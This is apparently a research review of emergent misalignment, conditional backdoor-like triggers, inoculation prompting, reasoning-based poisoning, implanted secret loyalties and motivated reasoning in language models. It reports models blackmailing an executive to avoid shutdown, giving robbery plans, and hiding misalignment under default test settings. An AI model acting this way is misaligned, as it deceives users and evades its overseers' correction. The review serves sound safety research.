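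This gives a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people. Some of them are more likely than others to give bad medical advice, so training on such advice makes the model more likely to imitate those people on other subjects too. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, with no other change, made it better at predicting the bad-advice examples, which supports this explanation.

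Experiments on other models gave similar results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in four open-weight models that misaligned fine-tuning also suppresses features connected with being an assistant. This is consistent with the change in o3-mini's reasoning, which named other characters after fine-tuning where it had often mentioned ChatGPT before.

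The link between the features and the chains of thought is still indirect, because Wang and colleagues found the features in GPT-4o and the named personas in o3-mini. Misaligned models may also describe themselves inaccurately. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model which of two AI systems it resembled, one aligned and one misaligned. Models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme sports advice picked the misaligned system in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice picked the aligned one every time, although they also gave harmful answers. When given ten attempts at each question, the legal model answered 92% of the questions harmfully at least once.

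### Repair with benign examples

Emergent misalignment looked easy to fix. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on secure code. About 120 examples lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, from one ambiguous answer, and they report that 200 suppress the misalignment fully. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%.

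There were already signs that the repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above its original level.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. Afterwards, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the eight usual test questions. Misaligned answers were ten times as common when the same questions came with an instruction to put the answer inside a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training data.

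Though ten times higher, the rate was still only 0.41%, or at most about ten bad answers, since the researchers collected no more than 2,400 answers in that condition. This is the closest test of the repair that Wang and colleagues proposed, and little misalignment remained. Repairing the model with secure code might leave even less, because it would cover the context in which the model learned to misbehave.

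The evidence is much stronger when the good and bad examples are mixed in one training set. Wang and colleagues had found that misalignment appeared only once the share of bad examples passed a threshold between 25% and 75%, so dilution seemed to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat. It gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time with the Python instruction. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 2.1% and 43.3%.

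The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to particular features of the training data. Benign data mostly removes the general tendency. The other remains and acts like an unintended backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what was in the bad data is unlikely to guess the trigger.

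### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also try to prevent narrow fine-tuning from causing broader misalignment. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model can then produce insecure code by following the prompt, so training puts less pressure on it to become malicious in general. Developers leave the instruction out when they deploy the model. The security-class prompts in Betley's experiment worked in much the same way.

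Inoculation works on the usual questions, but when Dubiński and colleagues gave inoculated models a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, the misalignment often came back. For GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" was enough. The same prompt did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

In a more extreme case, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt the identity of Hitler when a question includes a particular formatting instruction. When asked their names with that instruction, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Most models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never did so when tested without a system prompt. The rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the inoculation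 prompt back for the test, and it was also substantial when they told the models never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left much narrower triggers, so the exact numbers may not generalise.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the odd triggers. In Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that revived a suppressed behaviour tended to put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of internal states predicted revival better than similarity of wording did, though the evidence is only correlational.

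### Reasoning as a benign explanation

If a sentence in the prompt can explain away a bad answer, a model's own reasoning might do the same. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with trivia questions.

They first used a system prompt to instruct Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on, to answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, as if playing a game, and to answer everything else normally. They removed refusals, correct answers and answers that hinted at the deception, which left 6,000 confident wrong answers, each with its reasoning. They then made two training sets with the same answers, one with the reasoning and one without it.

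The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with about 670 billion weights, in three separate training runs per set, using the same system prompt in every example. They then asked the fine-tuned models the eight usual questions under four conditions: no system prompt, the exact training prompt, a harmless variant of it, and a prompt asking for correct answers. They switched reasoning off throughout these tests.

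Under the exact training prompt, the models trained without the reasoning gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the models trained with it. In an earlier experiment, in which Qwen3-32B had written its wrong answers without any reasoning, the rate was 18.4%. Under the other prompts, the models trained on either version behaved about as well as the original DeepSeek-V3.1.

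Dubiński and colleagues interpret this as a longer form of inoculation. The chain of thought might state that the user wants an incorrect answer and then give one. A model trained on this text learns that the wrong answer was part of a game, whereas a model trained only on the answer may instead learn that it is the kind of assistant that lies.

This is a reasonable idea, but the headline fall from 18.4% to 3.1% overstates the evidence for it. The 18.4% baseline used different answers, which the researchers had limited to eight words for unrelated reasons, while the answers in the new experiment had at least 20. The models therefore differed in more than whether they saw a chain of thought. With the reasoning deleted and only empty markers left, the rate was 6.3%, about a third of the baseline, so most of the fall must have come from the format, the answers themselves or something else. Comparing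 that 6.3% with the 3.1% gives a cleaner measure of what the reasoning contributed.

The answers may explain the drop, because Dubiński and colleagues also found more misalignment under the training prompt when the training text was less like what the model would have written itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment rose from 0.2% for the most natural wrong answers to 8.7% for much less natural ones. When the model trained on its own short wrong answers, without reasoning, the rate was 2.1%, slightly lower than with Qwen's reasoning included. If 20-word answers are more natural for DeepSeek than eight-word ones, that alone could account for much of the drop.

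The effect also did not appear in the other model they tried, Qwen3-32B, when they swapped the roles and trained it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1. They describe this in the main text as a weaker form of the same effect, but their appendix reports 17.0% misalignment with the reasoning included and 15–16% in the experiments without it, so including the reasoning did not reduce misalignment.

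The low rate may also be a result of testing with reasoning off. The models trained on chains of thought may have learned to misbehave after reasoning, and a test without reasoning would then miss some of the misalignment. This would be another case of conditional misalignment, with reasoning as the condition. Repeating the test with reasoning on would show whether this is right.

Inoculation is already used in practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in their reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude models. The models in that study reasoned throughout training and learned from their own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues think both features help explain why inoculation worked better there than in their own experiments. The evidence is stronger for learning from a model's own outputs, which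 helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but didn't reliably help Qwen3-32B.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Kaplan asked the same fine-tuned models the same questions with reasoning on and off, a comparison that most of these studies lack. He fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share that had subtly harmful answers. None of the training examples contained reasoning.

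Kaplan's main test used 30 scenarios, each phrased six ways, to test whether the model would turn down extra resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't require. A language model from another family judged the answers. He compared each version with one trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also change behaviour. He also asked 240 new medical questions.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
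|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | 0 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but its share of aligned answers was 30 points lower when reasoning was off. Because reasoning is on by default, a developer who tested only the default setting would have missed the misalignment.

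When Kaplan cut the chain of thought off after 256 tokens, leaving most chains unfinished, the reasoning still shrank the gap at 75% harmful data from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with filler, either a row of dots or one repeated sentence, reduced the gap from 23 points to 15, but the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

The model didn't seem to be planning something bad and then covering it up. When 75% of the data was harmful, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. When all of it was harmful, the more common mismatch was aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer, which occurred in 22 of 335 replies.

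Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that training on examples without reasoning mainly changed how the model answers directly, and affected its behaviour after reasoning much less. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect again. The last is that reasoning pushes every version so close to a perfect score that differences are hard to see, though he rightly says that this effect can't hide a 30-point gap.

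The first explanation might also account for the small gap in the DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment. If fine-tuning mainly affects the way of answering used in its examples, a model trained on chains of thought should misbehave less when answering directly, which could be why the rate was 3.1% rather than 6.3%. This is only a guess, because Dubiński and colleagues never tested those models with reasoning on, and Qwen3-32B showed no such reduction. Kaplan suggests fine-tuning on the same medical answers with reasoning included to see whether the protection disappears, which would test the idea directly.

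His result also has limits. He discarded any reply that ran out of tokens and asked again, and a later experiment suggested that this hid part of the change. When he instead cut long chains off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a gap of about 4 points remained at 75% harmful data. The questions also looked like test questions, although the ones that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others.

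Reasoning doesn't make models safer in general. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested four Qwen3 models that had no harmful fine-tuning on three standard sets of harmful requests. Misalignment was higher with reasoning on in all twelve comparisons. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 4.5% to 30.2% on one of the sets. These results don't contradict Kaplan's, because those tests measure whether a model goes along with a harmful request, whereas Kaplan's main test measures what it prefers for itself. They suggest that Kaplan's finding is about reasoning and a recently trained-in tendency, and shouldn't be generalised to all harmful behaviour.

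### How common the effect is

Fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't make most models broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on secure and insecure code, twice each, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version was significantly more misaligned than the secure one. The effect appeared in both runs for two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and in one run for three others. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o.

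Both models that showed the effect consistently had more than 200 billion weights, and across all the models, size correlated with the strength of the effect (r = 0.67). On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early would have avoided it with at least 90% of the task learned. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the effect to training for too long.

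That conclusion is too reassuring for other kinds of data. Kaplan's 9B model changed a great deal after fine-tuning on medical advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-32B was misaligned about 42% of the time after medical fine-tuning and not at all after fine-tuning on insecure code. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical experiments, early stopping avoided misalignment in only 67% of cases. Whatever the threshold is, it depends on the subject of the data as well as the size of the model.

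Low rates of misalignment also need to be compared with a careful baseline. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences, the usual scoring classed 5.9% of a model's coherent answers as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that both misalignment and its quick repair were very sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Once the researchers evened out those properties, a repair that had seemed almost immediate became a repeating cycle of misalignment and realignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, so a repair that lowers the total may leave one kind of misbehaviour untouched.

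Kaplan's model is at the small end of the size trend, so reasoning may not keep misalignment out of the answers in larger models. Chua and colleagues saw misaligned answers from the larger Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, but they trained it on entirely harmful data, and Kaplan's model also gave misaligned answers under that condition. Kaplan says the most pressing open question is whether reasoning hides as much misalignment in larger models when only part of the training data is harmful.

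## How reasoning can lead a model away from an implanted goal

Kaplan's small model gave far fewer misaligned answers when it reasoned before replying. Nobody had chosen that misalignment as a goal, but the result raises the hope that reasoning also works against goals that someone implants on purpose. To see what this hope depends on, take again the model that has to choose between the parts supplier it is secretly loyal to and a cheaper rival. For reasoning to erode the loyalty, four things have to happen:

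1. The goal comes up in the reasoning. The model writes something like "I want this supplier to get the order".
2. The model weighs the goal against its other values, such as honesty and concern for the user.
3. Those other values win.
4. The answer follows the reasoning, so the model recommends the rival.

Each of the four steps depends on the ones before it, so modest failure rates compound. If each step succeeded 80% of the time once the earlier ones had, reasoning would lead the model away from the implanted loyalty in only 41% of cases (0.8 to the fourth power). The 80% is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real rates.

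A fall in bad behaviour with reasoning on doesn't by itself confirm that the model considered the implanted goal and rejected it. When Kaplan cut his model's reasoning short, most of the improvement remained, so the model can't have needed to finish deliberating to get that much of it.

### Where each step can fail

The implanted goal may never appear openly in the reasoning, because loyalty to a supplier, for example, can be presented as an ordinary consideration such as the supplier's long experience. A bias may also act before reasoning can catch it. *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a study of models that trusted sources because they looked scholarly, traced that flaw to a stage before the chain of thought begins.

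Reasoning models seem better equipped than others to weigh competing considerations. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports that they test hypotheses in 22–52% of responses, against 4–18% for comparison models, and acknowledge uncertainty in 25–85%, against 4–28%. But these figures, like the study's self-correction rates, come from benchmarks and may not carry over to an implanted preference. The model might even use its loyalty as the standard for judging other considerations, or simply argue for that loyalty.

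Even if the model weighs the implanted goal against its other values, those values may be too weak to override it. An attacker who can fine-tune the model can weaken them deliberately, and ordinary training can weaken them by accident. In *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuning on logic and common-sense puzzles generally raised misalignment on two safety tests, although on another test the misalignment rate of one very small model fell by 4–5%. The other values may also override the goal only partly. For example, a model could mention both suppliers, list its favourite first and treat the conflict as settled.

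The final step, from reasoning to answer, is the most studied. Answers sometimes follow the reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint against Einstein into DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought. The model left him off a list, then gave academic-sounding reasons for the omission. But Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found that reasoning can make a model's advice less consistent with the values it claims to hold.

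Researchers wrote 4,941 everyday dilemmas and asked each model which of ten basic human values, such as security or achievement, it would encourage in the person asking. The model then gave advice, either immediately or after four prompted steps of reasoning, and another model judged which values the advice supported. They scored the agreement between stated values and advice on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.30. Reasoning lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.42 for GPT-4o, from 0.48 to 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.44 to 0.40 for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 0.48 to 0.50 for Gemini 3 Flash.

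These changes are small, but they follow a pattern. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice, while security and universalism carried over more often. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training for socially acceptable answers filters out the first three values. If so, an implanted goal that looks improper might also be left out of the answer, whatever the reasoning had concluded, while a goal that looks respectable would be kept.

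### Why facts can refute a belief but not a goal

Weighing matters so much in this argument because facts alone can't refute a goal. A model with enough knowledge can work out that an implanted belief is false, but a goal isn't a claim about the world that could be false. If the model has the goal of helping the supplier prosper, the fact that the rival is cheaper doesn't show that the goal is mistaken. It only shows that pursuing the goal will cost the user money. To reach a different decision, the model has to give more weight to that cost than to the supplier's success.

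The 18th-century philosopher David Hume made the same point about people. He held that reason can correct a desire only when the desire rests on a false belief or when the person has chosen the wrong means to satisfy it. The exception for false beliefs matters here because many goals rest on beliefs. If a model favours the supplier because it thinks the supplier's parts are safer, reading the test results could change its mind, but if it favours the supplier for no further reason, there is no belief for the results to correct.

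Implanted beliefs are also fairly durable, though reasoning might be expected to work better against them than against implanted goals. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents that treated them as true. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers then told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but its belief fell only slightly. Most of the beliefs also survived a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions.

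To test whether longer reasoning would reduce a model's belief in false facts, Slocum and colleagues implanted six in Qwen3-32B, one at a time, and varied how much it reasoned before answering. Their methods included asking for 0 to 30 steps and forcing exact budgets of up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself. They always told it to think critically and look for contradictions. None of the methods consistently reduced belief in the false facts. In one chain of thought, the model compared the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F with the 450°F it had learned from the false documents, and settled on 450°F. It rarely reversed a position it had taken early in its reasoning.

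The beliefs the model did reject were mostly those that contradicted basic knowledge, and even then it had to be looking for the error. The version with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it. It had the knowledge to reject the law but did not apply that knowledge during ordinary work. Similarly, a model with an implanted goal could value honesty but never have occasion to check the goal against it.

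Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test normative beliefs (beliefs about what is good or right), which would be closer to goals. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to a direct comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 1,000 reasoning examples and altered only the chain of thought in ten of them, leaving every question and final answer correct. One set of alterations promoted a fictional chemistry textbook. Another spread the false idea that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic, when many other ring-shaped molecules also have this kind of chemical stability.

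On 100 new questions, the model recommended the textbook 79% of the time and repeated the false idea 43% of the time. The researchers then varied the limit on the length of its reasoning. The model recommended the textbook about 80% of the time at every limit. It repeated the false idea 12% less often as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the rate recovered at 4,096 tokens and above.

The distinction between beliefs and goals predicts this result, at least up to 2,048 tokens. The model knows some chemistry that counts against the false idea, but nothing that counts against wanting to recommend a book. However, with 100 questions, a change of that size could be chance, and the recovery at longer limits suggests that extra reasoning can also bring a false idea back. The textbook is also an awkward example of a goal, because promoting it involves the false belief that it exists, which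 longer reasoning didn't expose either.

### Corrupted reasoning and clean answers

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers looks more encouraging. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) also corrupted only the reasoning in some training examples, and found that most of the corruption never reached the model's answers.

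They used a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a public set of 1,000 worked examples, to which they added up to 210 corrupted ones. In a corrupted example, the chain of thought begins on one mathematics problem, then switches to a different one, described as equivalent, and solves that instead. For example, it might switch from a factorial problem to one about Fibonacci numbers. The question and the final answer stayed correct.

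The researchers then asked 400 new questions of the same kinds, 100 for each of four problems. They counted a chain of thought as corrupted only if it ended on the wrong problem, and an answer as corrupted only if it addressed a different problem from the one in the question. The last column below is the rate of corrupted answers divided by the rate of corrupted chains of thought.

| Corrupted training examples | Corrupted chains of thought | Corrupted answers | Share carried over |
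|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.25% | 3.25% | 32% |
| 90 | 23.75% | 5.50% | 23% |
| 120 | 30.75% | 4.50% | 15% |
| 150 | 58.00% | 11.75% | 20% |
| 180 | 57.50% | 13.00% | 23% |
| 210 | 63.75% | 14.00% | 22% |

With the largest number of corrupted examples, 255 of the 400 chains of thought ended on the wrong problem, but only 56 answers did. So about 22% of the corrupted chains of thought led to corrupted answers, or slightly fewer if some corrupted answers followed sound reasoning. The shares were similar in two further sets of problems about programming, at 22% and 23%. Adding corrupted examples made corrupted reasoning much more common but did not clearly change the share that carried over to the answer.

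Foerster and colleagues offer two explanations for how a model can answer the original question despite a corrupted chain of thought. In self-correction, the model notices that the problem in its reasoning doesn't match the one it was asked and reasons its way back. This resembles the erosion argument, except that the model reasons its way out of a false step instead of an implanted goal. In a disconnect, the chain of thought stays corrupted to the end, and the model then answers as if the reasoning had not happened.

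Most of the samples showed the disconnect. The model openly debated the mismatch in only 17 of 680 outputs (2.5%), and even then it didn't always reach the right answer. In one case it went back and forth between the factorial and Fibonacci versions, considered whether the question had been mistranslated from Chinese, and settled on the wrong version. The researchers say larger or more capable models might correct themselves more often.

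Self-correction within the reasoning cannot explain the fall from 63.75% to 14%, because a chain of thought counted as corrupted only if it ended on the wrong problem. Any chain that returned to the right problem was already excluded from the 63.75%. Nearly all of the fall must therefore have happened after the reasoning ended.

Foerster and colleagues hypothesize that the model tied corrupted reasoning to the special marker that opens its chain of thought, and correct reasoning to the marker that opens its answer. Some outputs contained extra markers by mistake, and the model could switch from one problem to another at each of them. This fits the disconnect between its chain of thought and its answer.

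Reasoning can erode an implanted goal only if the model's answers reliably follow its reasoning. In this experiment, the answer did not follow the reasoning about four times out of five. That disconnect protected the answers here because the reasoning was corrupted and the model's habits of answering were sound. A model with a secret loyalty could instead reason fairly and then recommend its principal out of trained habit.

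Another, simpler objection to treating the result as a sign of robustness is that every corrupted chain of thought in the training data came with a correct answer, so the model never learned to act on the corruption. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that their training should in principle have taught the model to ignore the corrupted passages.

One of their follow-up tests supports the objection. They added corrupted answers to the training examples for one of the three false equivalences and kept the answers for the other two correct. The rate of corrupted answers rose to 84% for that equivalence but averaged 14% for the other two, no higher than before. An attacker who wants a model to pursue a goal would normally train it on examples of the behaviour, so the 84% is probably a better guide to an implanted goal than the 14%.

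The most likely reason Chaudhari and colleagues still reached 79% with correct answers throughout is that they tested on a different task from the one they trained on. Foerster's model had seen many corrupted chains of thought about factorials followed by correct answers, which taught it to disregard the corruption on the kind of question it later faced. Chaudhari's model had learned to ignore the textbook when solving chemistry problems, but had seen no examples of how to answer requests for book recommendations. Also, a factorial has a right answer that the model can work out again from the question, unlike a request for a good textbook.

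### Training models to reason about written principles

If models don't reliably weigh their goals unprompted, developers could train them to check their behaviour against explicit standards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes such a method, which the company used on its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then puts the relevant safety rules in the prompt and collects chains of thought that refer to them. Next, it removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text, so the model has to recall the rules and reason about them by itself. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that can see the rules.

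OpenAI reported that its o1 model outperformed GPT-4o and other leading models of the time on safety tests, resisting more attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. In a published example, a user hides an improper request in a simple code, and the model decodes it, recalls the policy and refuses. In such tests the model can compare the user's request with a rule, but a covert goal comes from the model's own training and may not break any rule. For example, a policy on illegal activity would not stop a model from recommending a mediocre supplier.

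Later work at Anthropic suggests that reasons in the training data matter more than rules or examples of good behaviour alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in pursuit of its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of trials. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also contained careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

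A much smaller dataset worked equally well, even though it only showed the model advising users about their own ethical dilemmas. Its quality depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues turned extended thinking off in all these datasets, so the reasons appeared in the reply to the user. Their results show that training on reasons changes a model's behaviour more than training on good behaviour alone, but they don't show that the model behaves better because it reasons before answering.

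The published sample responses illustrate what weighing a goal looks like. In one scenario, the prompt gives the model the goal of serving American interests, and the model learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one response without the new training, the model weighed the conflict and called blackmail an ethical grey area, but chose it because being shut down would end its ability to serve American interests. After training on the advice data, the model considered five options, including blackmail and raising concerns about the timeline, and decided to comply with the shutdown.

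Even in the better response, the model kept its goal. It concluded that it should serve American interests by legitimate means, which did not include threatening someone. Ethical reasoning of this sort limits what a model will do for its goal, so it would help a great deal against a loyalty that called for blackmail but much less against one that called for slightly slanted product advice. The goal also came from the prompt, where the model could read it, rather than from its weights.

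Another approach applies the principles after the model has drafted an answer. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five open models to write a draft, criticise it against a list of principles in the prompt, and revise it if necessary. The lists changed from one training example to the next, so the models had to learn to check a draft against whatever principles they were given. On principles the models had never seen, a language model acting as judge preferred their answers in 82.5–94.7% of comparisons with models that only had the principles in the prompt, and in 66.8–86.9% of comparisons with models that were instructed to criticise and revise but not trained to do so.

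This approach doesn't require the goal to come up in the reasoning. A principle such as "treat competing products fairly" could expose a slanted draft even if the model never mentioned its loyalty. But the same model writes and criticizes the draft, and a loyal model might criticize its own draft too leniently. Someone would also have to think of the right principle in advance. Bell and colleagues did not test a model with a hidden goal.

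Some evidence suggests that teaching a model to reason leaves its older dispositions in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones. The small models learned to reason in the same style but still gave unsafe answers, often after what looked like proper reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time.

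Pathmanathan and Huang also found that a model's internal state resembled that of the original model, from before safety training, more closely after an unsafe answer than after a safe one. Picking the response whose internal state was furthest from the original model's cut successful attacks by 28–35% on average across three tests, but somewhat reduced general ability. They conclude that the unsafe answers come from the original model. An implanted goal already in the weights could survive safety training in the same way, although they did not study one.

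### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have taken a model with a known secret loyalty, asked it to reflect on that loyalty, and compared its behaviour with and without the reflection. Chaudhari and colleagues came closest with their test of the textbook promotion, in which longer reasoning made no difference. They had no condition without reasoning and did not ask the model to consider whether it should be promoting anything. The same paper mentions earlier work in which models learned backdoors with reasoning off and kept them when it was turned back on. Kaplan compared his models with reasoning on and off, but they had a general tendency to misbehave rather than a specific goal to reflect on.

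Researchers who implant behaviours in models have mostly focused on other questions. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tabulates what earlier studies of this kind measured. *Sleeper Agents*, the work of Slocum and colleagues and a 2025 study of hidden objectives by Marks and colleagues all reported how often the implanted behaviour appeared. The 2026 paper gives *Sleeper Agents* partial credit for measuring whether the model's chain of thought still looked natural afterwards, and gives the other two none.

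A direct test could use models such as those in *AuditBench* (2026), which have different hidden behaviours and were trained in several ways so that some are harder to uncover than others. The test would run them with reasoning off, with ordinary reasoning, and with an instruction to ask whether each recommendation serves the user or someone else. Scoring each chain of thought for the four steps separately would show at which step reasoning stops weakening the goal. If the goal rarely came up, an instruction to look for it might help, but a model that named its goal, rejected it and then acted on it anyway would need a different remedy.

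It would also help to implant a matching belief in a second copy of the model, for example that the supplier's parts last twice as long as anyone else's. Both copies would then get the same evidence that the belief is false. The copy with the belief should change its recommendation if reasoning works at all. Any further gap between the copies would measure how much harder a goal is to dislodge than a false belief.

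## How models justify trained goals in their reasoning

When a trained goal comes up in a model's chain of thought, the model may argue for the goal instead of weighing it fairly. This is called motivated reasoning. For example, a model secretly loyal to a parts supplier might dwell on the supplier's long experience and barely mention its price. Psychologists developed the idea to describe people, and Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, applied it to language models and measured how it grows during training.

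### Biased reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misrepresents the process that produced the answer. Motivated reasoning is a fault in the process itself. Howe and Carroll treat the two as independent, so a chain of thought can have either fault, both or neither:

| | The text reflects how the model reached its answer | The text does not reflect it |
|---|---|---|
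| Even-handed reasoning | The model compares price and quality and recommends whichever part comes out ahead | The model writes a fair comparison, but its loyalty decides the answer |
| Motivated reasoning | The model's loyalty leads it to overrate the supplier's experience, and the recommendation follows from that | The model's loyalty decides the answer, and the model then writes a slanted case for it |

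A reviewer will find it hard to catch a model whose reasoning is biased but faithful. One common test of faithfulness is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. A model trained to favour one supplier would pass if its recommendation really did depend on its slanted argument. The reasoning would still mislead readers, because they would see good arguments for the supplier but not how little weight the model would have given the same arguments for a rival. A better test would be to swap the facts about the two companies. If the model had recommended the supplier for its long experience over a cheaper rival, it might argue that price matters most once the supplier was the cheaper one and the rival had the experience.

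### Ten rounds of training against written principles

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. The other four used everyday choices, either between a safe option and a gamble or between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They trained separate models in opposite directions on each kind of choice, so one model learned to recommend the gamble and another the safe option.

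The model reasoned before every answer throughout training. In each of ten rounds, it wrote 16 responses to every training question. An automatic scorer rated them, and the model was trained to imitate the best and avoid the worst. For harmful requests, the scorer was another copy of Llama 3 8B, which gave 1 for a refusal and 10 for full compliance. For the choices, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 if it didn't. Howe and Carroll didn't directly reward or penalize what the reasoning said, so any change in it was a side effect of rewarding the answers.

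They then tested the models on 58 to 62 new questions per setting, this time with a system prompt containing a list of principles, called a constitution, that opposed the training. The model rewarded for recommending the immediate payoff was told to follow principles that favoured the later one, and the model rewarded for answering harmful requests was told to think about the user's intent and the risks of answering.

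In all five settings, the models followed the principles less and justified themselves more as training went on. One model at first refused to explain how to rob a bank at gunpoint, but gave a plan after four rounds of training. In another case, the model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so lead to social change. In one of the choice settings, a model that was supposed to pick the greatest long-term benefit picked the immediate reward. It misread a principle about being helpful and said it might not even need the later reward in a year.

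The paired settings are the most informative part of the design because models trained towards caution and models trained towards risk both found good-sounding reasons to ignore their principles. If cautious advice were just easier to defend than risky advice, only the models trained towards caution would have done so. The direction of training therefore determined which side the arguments took, much as in the test of swapping the facts.

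### How they scored the reasoning

Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave it the principles, the user's question and the reasoning, along with a description of motivated reasoning and its signs, such as logical jumps and vague statements. Their first choices, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused to score most of the harmful material.

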